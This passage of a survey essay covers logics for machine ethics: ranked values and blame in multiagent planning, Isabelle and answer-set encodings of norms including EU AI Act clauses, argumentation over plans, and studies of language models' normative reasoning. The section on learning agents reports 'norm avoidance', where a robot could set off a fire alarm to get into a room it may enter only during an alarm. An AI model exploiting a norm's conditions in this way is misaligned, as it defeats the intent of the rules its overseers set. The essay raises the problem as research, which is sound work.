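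A central planner can compare joint plans as before. If Rob has only one toy, no joint plan satisfies every value, and the best ones give the toy to one of the children. If equality came first and the two values about having a toy came last, Rob would keep the toy.

Without a central planner, Rob does not know what the children will do, and each of its plans has many possible outcomes. The 2023 paper considers four criteria:

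- An optimistic agent compares the best outcome of each plan.
- A pessimistic agent compares the worst outcome of each plan.
- An agent anticipates active blame for violating a value if its plan guarantees the violation and the violation was avoidable.
- An agent anticipates passive blame if, for some choice by the others, the value is violated and a different plan of its own would have prevented this.

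Optimism and pessimism often fail to distinguish between plans. If several agents could empty a bin, an optimist sees no reason to do it, because in the best case somebody else will. If Rob is a pessimist, every plan looks equally bad, even taking toys from the children, because in the worst case Adam blocks all its moves while Beth violates as many values as possible. The criteria based on blame help in both cases. An agent that leaves the bin alone risks passive blame, and Rob incurs blame for violating property only if it does so itself.

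All four criteria come apart in a one-step version of an example from Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. Two cars are at a junction, and each can go or wait. They collide if both go. For the first car, avoiding a collision ranks above getting across:

| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | Crosses safely | Safe, but does not cross |
| Worst outcome | Collision | Safe, but does not cross |
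| Active blame | None | For not crossing |
| Passive blame | For a collision | For not crossing |

An optimistic agent goes, while a pessimistic one waits. An agent that avoids active blame also goes, because waiting guarantees that it won't cross, whereas going doesn't guarantee a collision. An agent that avoids passive blame for the more important value waits. Grandi and colleagues define blame but don't give a complete ordering of plans by it, so this last comparison needs an extra rule that ranks blame by the priority of the value.

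Optimistic comparison, pessimistic comparison and both tests for blame are PSPACE-complete. Parker and colleagues prove that anticipating passive responsibility is only NP-complete in their setting. There, the other agents' plans are as long as the agent's own, so a machine can guess them and check the result quickly. But the test for blame allows plans up to a length k, and such a plan can be exponentially longer than the numeral for k.

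### Coordination, regret and excuses

Parker and colleagues also show that avoiding responsibility can coordinate agents who cannot communicate. Suppose no agent's plan exposes it to passive responsibility for violating a value. Then the agents satisfy the value, unless it was impossible to satisfy. The proof uses a third kind of responsibility, which an agent has if it belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have done so without that agent. When three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, none of them is actively or passively responsible, but each is responsible in this third sense. The proof has three steps:

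1. If an avoidable violation occurs, at least one agent is responsible for it in the third sense.
2. Any such agent could have anticipated passive responsibility when it chose its plan.
3. So if no agent anticipated passive responsibility, no avoidable violation occurs.

The theorem does not guarantee that such plans exist. The two drivers on a narrow road have no such plans, because they avoid a crash only if exactly one of them swerves. Whatever one driver does, the other may do the same, and then the first could have prevented the crash by choosing differently.

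*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, by the same three researchers, deals with such cases by allowing excuses, and it covers several ranked values. It compares an agent's choice with an alternative the agent could have chosen. The agent's responsibility includes the values its choice violated but the alternative would have satisfied and, as compensation, the values its choice satisfied but the alternative would have violated. The agent has an excuse if the other agents might have acted in a way that made its choice turn out better than the alternative.

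Two theorems connect this to decision theory. A strategy minimises the worst responsibility an agent may incur exactly when it minimises the agent's worst regret. It minimises responsibility without an excuse exactly when no other strategy dominates it. At least one strategy always minimises both kinds of responsibility. At the junction, neither going nor waiting dominates the other, so the first car has an excuse either way. But the worst regret from going is over an avoidable collision, while the worst from waiting is only over a missed chance to cross, so the car should wait.

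De Giacomo and colleagues study these notions for a single value and an agent that reacts to its environment. A robot that wants a plant to be watered exactly once, but doesn't know when it will rain, cannot rule out passive responsibility for failing, but it can always rule out inexcusable responsibility by following a strategy that no other dominates. Checking for inexcusable responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the value, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially.

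### The objection to strict priority

Under either ordering, the smallest advantage at a higher level outweighs any loss at the levels below. The "dutiful" rescue robot in *Moral Rebel Agents* behaves this way. It picks up other victims only if it can still save the person its user assigned, so if stopping to rescue two others would prevent it from saving that person, it would drive past them.

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* uses priorities instead of numerical weights so that many minor values, such as politeness, can never override safety. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives a similar argument against simple sums. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people accept.

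This is a good reason to reject some choices of weights, but not weighting itself. If the list of values is finite, weights can reproduce the quantitative ordering exactly, as long as each value weighs more than all lower-level values combined. For the night delivery, giving 3 points to each level 1 value and 1 point to each level 2 value yields 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, the same order as before. So strict priority is an extreme choice of weights, and a designer has to defend it for the particular values involved.

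A strict priority order is easier to defend when the designer separates the levels carefully. "Never do anything dangerous" covers both serious and slight hazards, so if it ranks first, the robot will delay an urgent blood delivery to avoid bruising someone's toe. The designer can split the value, putting "no serious danger" first, "urgent blood arrives on time" second and "no slight danger" third. Splitting also helps with repeated violations. Once the robot has annoyed one person, it has already violated "never annoy anyone" and has no reason to avoid annoying ten more, unless a further value limits the number. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that can be satisfied by degrees.

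Another remedy is to ignore small differences. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* includes a utilitarian principle that accepts any action whose total value is within a fixed tolerance of the best. If we apply this to a list of priorities, we compare plans that nearly tie on one value by the next value on the list. But comparing plans in pairs this way can produce a cycle. Suppose plans A, B and C have risks of 0, 1 and 2, the tolerance is 1, and the riskier plans are faster. Then C beats B on speed and B beats A on speed, but A beats C on safety.

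Measuring the tolerance from the safest available plan removes the cycle, and the robot chooses the plan with risk 1. But if the plan with risk 0 becomes unavailable, the robot switches to the plan with risk 2, even though the two remaining plans have not changed.

The objection is strongest when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving, so the expected number of deaths is 0.84. If he steals the insulin, it is 0.5, counting the risk to both. If a ban on theft ranks first, Hal must wait however bad the odds are. If the expected number of deaths ranks first, he should steal even if that only reduces it from 0.84 to 0.839. Lower-ranked values would then matter only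 when plans have exactly the same expected number of deaths, which is rare.

In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li and colleagues (2023) score each history by how far it falls short of the prioritised goals, and minimise the expected score. A tiny risk to an important goal can then be worth taking for a large enough benefit elsewhere. The size of the benefit needed depends on the distances between the scores, as in the miners' puzzle.

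## Running these logics on machines and their use in machine ethics

Most of the logics described so far come with definitions and proofs but no program to run them. To get a verdict on a particular case, somebody has to write the norms and facts in a form that software can process. Researchers have translated deontic logics into the language of proof assistants, written obligations as constraints in logic programs, and turned the results of a modal logic into arguments about what to do.

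### A proof assistant applied to the EU AI Act

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks proofs in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things. Higher-order logic has no built-in operator for obligation, but LogiKEy, a method developed by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, defines one. Each deontic formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. In standard deontic logic, O φ returns true at a world when φ returns true at all of that world's ideal alternatives. Isabelle's automatic provers can work with this definition even though nobody designed them for deontic logic.

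Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, applied the method to sample paragraphs of the European Union's law on AI. One example combines Article 16, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them comply with the law, with Article 20, which covers systems that don't comply. The encoding has five premises:

1. System l is high-risk.
2. Every high-risk system ought to comply.
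3. If a high-risk system does not comply, its provider ought to inform the authorities.
4. It ought to be that if a high-risk system complies, its provider does not report it.
5. System l does not comply.

Isabelle proves that the provider of l ought to inform the authorities, using only premises 1, 3 and 5 and no special property of obligation. The premises have the structure of Chisholm's paradox. They are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, where premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that the provider ought not to inform the authorities. Lawniczak therefore uses a logic by Carmo and Jones, in which Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, found a model where all the premises are true.

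Isabelle can't check whether the premises match the law. The part of Article 20 that Lawniczak quotes requires corrective action and notice to distributors, deployers and importers, not notice to the authorities. It also applies as soon as the provider has reason to think the system does not comply, whereas premise 3 applies only if the system actually does not comply. Premise 4 is not in the Act. Lawniczak concedes that "need not" may fit a similar sentence better than "must not". With "need not" in premise 4, the contradiction disappears even in standard deontic logic, so this example may not need the stronger logic.

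Duties that fall on particular agents, such as importers, were harder to handle. Lawniczak embedded a temporal deontic STIT logic, and the provers derived most of its axioms, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because all the logic's models are infinite. Results were little better for two simpler extensions of Carmo and Jones's logic. Nitpick found models with at most two worlds for one extension and only single-world models for the other, and in a single world what happens cannot differ from what ought to happen. The experiments did not cover beliefs, deadlines, exceptions or vague terms, all of which Lawniczak found in the Act.

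### Obligations as constraints in a logic program

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a solver computes "answer sets", the consistent sets of conclusions that a program supports. It has two kinds of negation, `-p`, which means that p is false, and `not p`, which means that the program cannot establish p. A rule with nothing to the left of `:-` is a constraint, which removes every answer set in which its right-hand side is true.

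Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write the obligation that p as the constraint `:- not p`, which removes every answer set without p. The example of the dog and the warning sign becomes:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `dog :- not -dog, not dog.` | There ought to be no dog, unless there is one anyway |
| `:- -dog, not -warning_sign.` | If there is no dog, there ought to be no sign |
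| `:- dog, not warning_sign.` | If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign |
| `dog.` | There is a dog |

The solver may assume either that there is a sign or that there isn't. Because there is a dog, `not dog` is false and the first rule has no effect. The third rule removes the answer set with a dog and no sign. The only remaining answer set contains a dog and a sign, so there ought to be a sign. If the last line is `-dog` instead, the answer set contains no dog and no sign.

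This avoids the contradiction, but the ban on dogs disappears once somebody violates it, as it did in input/output logic. Gupta and colleagues consider this natural, since people also drop an obligation once they have broken it. Their asparagus program has the same form, with asparagus cancelling the ban on eating with your fingers. But eating asparagus with your fingers is an exception to a rule, whereas keeping a dog violates one. Because the two programs treat exceptions and violations the same way, nobody can use them to tell who has done something wrong.

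The programmer also has to foresee each violation. If the ban on dogs were written as the plain constraint `:- not -dog`, the fact that there is a dog would remove every answer set, and the program would output nothing about the sign.

Gupta and colleagues tried the method on the classic paradoxes and on a longer example, in which John has borrowed a friend's car and ought to return it by noon with the battery charged. The program cancels the duty to return the car if it is wrecked, so John can escape the duty by wrecking the car himself.

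### Several ethical theories in one program

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use answer set programming to compare ethical theories. They criticise earlier programs in which the programmer states that an action amounts to something such as intentional killing. Their framework derives such judgements with four models. The first computes what happens after each action, the second traces what caused what, the third determines which events are good or bad, and the fourth determines which actions are permissible.

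In their test case, a doctor has to choose between three experimental treatments. The outcomes for 100 patients are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients cured by Gamma survive only because they receive organs from the thirty who die.

The rule for act utilitarianism makes an action impermissible if another action has a higher total weight. If each cure counts as 1 and each death as −1, Alpha and Beta score less than Gamma, so only Gamma is permissible. Under the doctrine of double effect, only Beta is permissible. The doctrine forbids achieving a good effect by means of a bad one and requires the good effects to outweigh the bad. Gamma fails the first condition because the deaths lead to cures in the causal model, and Alpha fails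 the second.

Replacing the third model changes the utilitarian verdict. Suppose the doctor instead evaluates events by the right to life. Every event that does not violate this right counts as good, even when a patient's condition stays the same. The scores become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so utilitarianism now permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest patients.

Berreby and colleagues apply eight principles to the case, and some of their encodings are doubtful. Their rule for Kant's ban on using people merely as means forbids any action that affects somebody in a way the agent doesn't aim at. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would therefore be impermissible, although it doesn't use that patient as a means. In the printed program, one condition of the doctrine of double effect refers to another principle by the wrong name, so the condition never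 applies and Alpha would be permissible, contrary to the published verdict. A reader can find such errors because each verdict depends on a few explicit rules.

The case is a proof of concept, and its figures are invented. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) also models invented cases, including the trolley problem and a personal assistant that lies.

### Arguments for and against plans

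Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, use a modal logic to find out what each plan does and then use argumentation to choose between plans. In their example, a robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It ranks safety above its own good condition, and its own good condition above privacy. There are three routes:

| Route | Values promoted | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
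| Through the neighbour's garden | None | Privacy |
| By the path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| By the path, then across the road safely and through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

The method has four steps:

1. Verify in the modal logic that each route leads to the pharmacy, and record which values it promotes or demotes.
2. Create an argument for a route from each value it promotes, and an argument against it from each value it demotes.
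3. Let arguments for different routes attack each other, and let arguments for and against the same route attack each other. An attack succeeds unless it comes from the less important value.
4. Accept a set of arguments if none of them defeats another and the set defeats every argument that defeats one of its members.

The safety argument for the third route defeats both the argument about water and the privacy argument for the second route. There is no argument for the garden route, so the robot takes the third.

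Luo and colleagues prove that an acceptable set never supports two different plans. Their method can select a plan that demotes the most important value, although they state that it never does. Suppose safety is the most important value, and a route promotes it at one crossing and demotes it at the next. The arguments for and against the route then defeat each other, each belongs to a separate acceptable set, and the route counts as optimal.

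The method also ignores some differences that should matter. If there were a second safe route that avoided water, the robot could choose either, because the safety arguments for the two routes would defeat each other and the argument about water is too weak to break the tie. With the value bases of Grandi and colleagues, which use lower-ranked values as tiebreakers, the robot would take the dry route. A route that affects no values has no argument in its favour, so the robot would never take it, even if every other route were dangerous.

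### Language models and theorem provers

The examples so far show that an encoding can produce an intended verdict, but not how often it will do so on cases its designers didn't choose. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) measured success on 103 cases, 47 of which involve reasoning typical of bioethics. In one, a patient with a high fever is too confused to make a competent decision and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation has to show why the doctor ought to treat the patient anyway.

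A language model translates the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into formulas, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both long outdated, with four logics. GPT-4o performed best with KD, called standard deontic logic above, producing a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67 per cent), the highest rate of any combination.

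KD ranked first, although it can't handle Chisholm's paradox. Its simple syntax may be part of the reason, since the models made more syntax errors in the two logics of conditional obligation. Ordinary first-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer valid explanations overall, though it did best on commonsense reasoning.

A success means only that the conclusion follows from the premises and the revised explanation. The model may have reached it by adding a false premise or mistranslating a sentence. The 78 per cent figure therefore measures how often the system builds a valid argument, not how often it gives the right moral answer.

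Researchers also use deontic logic to test language models without a prover. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 640 problems about simple inferences, such as the step from "obligatory" to "permitted". Even the best models they tested were often inconsistent. Some treated this step differently from the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Negation made problems harder, and the models, like people, tended to accept conclusions that matched common sense.

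Some of the errors may come from the English sentences. For example, the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" is classed as valid. The second sentence suggests that you may also choose not to, so a model that rejects the inference may be reflecting a part of the English meaning that the formula leaves out. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines a related problem, how modal expressions affect language models' normative judgements.

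### Do language models contradict themselves?

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four scenarios to test whether language models apply one ethical theory consistently. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Each scenario has nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 responses.

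Software agents based on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, turned the responses into formulas. They assigned a symbol to each claim and used modal operators for words such as "may" and "must". For example, one response grants that the lie may seem compassionate but objects that it raises concerns about manipulation. With L for the lie, A for its seeming compassionate and R for the concerns, this becomes L → (◇A ∧ □R). Nokhiz and colleagues then compared the three responses that each model gave for each scenario and theory, two at a time, and recorded these conflicts:

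| | GPT-OSS | Llama | Mistral | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 pairs | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |
| Total | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 19 of 108 |

Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise a contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent, which comes from 7 of the 9 pairs for the dementia scenario under deontology. The rate across the whole study is about 18 per cent. The printed averages for utilitarianism (22 per cent) and virtue ethics (about 14 per cent) are too high. Averages calculated from the rows of the tables are 19 and 8 per cent.

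Even 18 per cent may be too high, because none of the three conflicts that the study works through in detail is a clear contradiction:

- In the dementia scenario, one response makes the morality of the choice depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm. The translation turns "depends on" into "if and only if" and counts the difference in meaning as a conflict, but all the formulas can be true together.
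- In a scenario about library funding, one response calls equal funding "morally correct", which the translation turns into an obligation. The other response calls a different policy possibly justifiable. Both policies could be permissible.
- In a scenario about an employee who has broken company rules, one response allows that dismissal may be the only correct option at a strict company. The other requires the manager to explore alternatives first. The conflict depends on an added assumption that a manager who dismisses somebody has not explored alternatives.

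The prompts differ in content as well as style. In the dementia scenario, one prompt asks whether it is right to lie and another whether it is right to tell the truth. In the library scenario, one states that funding small branches produces the most benefit and another that equal funding reduces total library use, so a consistent utilitarian should answer them differently.

The method can also miss a contradiction if the translators used different symbols for the claim on which two responses disagree. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation loses nuance and that four scenarios are few. Their study shows that formal notation makes alleged contradictions easy to inspect, but it does not reliably estimate how often these models contradict themselves.

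### Norms for agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Designers can penalise it for breaking norms, but Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that penalties do not guarantee what it will learn. A system that reasons only from explicit norms is easier to inspect but performs poorly in large, uncertain environments. Alcaraz therefore combines learning with explicit reasoning about norms. A symbolic component weighs the arguments of several stakeholders to decide whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns to pursue its task while respecting the norms that apply.

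Alcaraz also identifies a problem called "norm avoidance", in which an agent exploits the conditions under which a norm stops applying. For example, a robot that may enter a room only during a fire alarm could set off the alarm to get in. The car program has the same loophole, but John would have to think of wrecking the car, while a learning agent may discover such a trick by trial and error.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) expresses the constraints in a STIT logic for agents that act under uncertainty. It describes outcomes in a probabilistic temporal logic, so existing model-checking tools can help determine the agent's obligations. The method does not yet handle conflicting norms. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes another way to combine neural and symbolic components, based on reasons.

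### What logic offers machine ethics

The main argument for these logics is that the reasons for a verdict are the premises that produced it. If the pharmacy robot returns wet, its owner can see that it ranked safety above staying dry and can change the ranking. Researchers can also prove general properties of a method before anybody uses it, as Luo and colleagues do. Other people can check those proofs and programs and find errors, such as the wrong name in the program for double effect.

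These advantages apply only to the part of the system that uses the logic. In a combined system, the learned component may still perform an action that the symbolic component has correctly classified as forbidden. A designer who wants a guarantee about behaviour has to let the symbolic component block actions, not only penalise them during training.

### Objections and replies

Somebody has to supply the values and norms. Alcaraz notes that designers often have to write them by hand, and that the exceptions are even harder to list. In the doctor's program, replacing helpfulness with the right to life was enough to change the utilitarian verdict from Gamma to Alpha. Defenders can reply that every moral decision system gets its values from somewhere, and that in a logic people can read them and argue about them. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for and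 against applying a norm. This reduces the work, but people still have to decide whether the norms found in the data are good.

A deeper objection is that a logic can be applied only after somebody has described the situation. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. "Do no harm" does not specify what counts as harm in a new situation, and a further rule defining harm would also need interpretation. Lawniczak's encoding of the AI Act's prohibitions illustrates the problem. It takes as given facts such as "it uses a subliminal technique" and "its purpose is to distort behaviour" and derives that the system is prohibited, but the outcome of a court case would depend on whether those descriptions were correct.

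Graff's *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) is about "moral sensitivity", which is what philosophers call the ability to notice what is morally relevant. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, which cites Graff, considers whether this ability depends on having a body, with hormones, feelings and a sense of its own internal state, and whether machines could emulate these processes. Lorini instead uses "moral sensitivity" for a number that represents how much weight an agent gives its values relative to its desires, so an agent with the highest possible number may still fail to notice that somebody is in distress.

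One reply is to let a learned component handle perception and use the logic only to reason from its output. Language models can now describe a situation in detail and translate the description into formulas, as in the experiments of Farjami and colleagues. This makes the objection less serious in practice, but the uncertainty is now in the translation, where no proof can remove it. Another reply is to use the logic only where people have already agreed on the categories, as in a hospital's rules about sterile rooms.

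Robert Sparrow's objection is more general. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023), a reply to Sparrow, describes his view as being that ethics is more complex, more personal and in many ways more subjective than machine ethicists acknowledge. If Sparrow is right, deriving obligations does not make a program a moral agent. But many uses of these logics don't require a moral agent. A program that warns a company that it ought to withdraw a product can be useful even if nobody thinks the program has a conscience.

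Most of the logics also assume that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know everything that follows from what they know. In these logics, a robot may therefore count as responsible for harm that no computer could have predicted in time. Some systems relax this assumption, including de Lima and colleagues' logic of explicit beliefs and Glavaničová and Pascucci's weakest system. A designer could also treat the robot as knowing only what its prover can derive within a second. But then a manufacturer could reduce its robots' duties and responsibility by installing slower processors.

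The last objection is that moral reasoning takes too much computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) finds that most problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The difficulties arise from planning, causal inference, other agents' strategies and learning as well as from logic, so they also affect learned systems, which avoid long computations by accepting approximate answers. Systems based on logic can do the same, but they then lose some of their guarantees.

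How much the running time matters depends on when the reasoning takes place. A company that checks a product against the AI Act can let a prover run overnight. A car at a junction can't wait that long, so its designers would have to work out the verdicts for typical situations in advance and decide what the car should do in situations they did not foresee.
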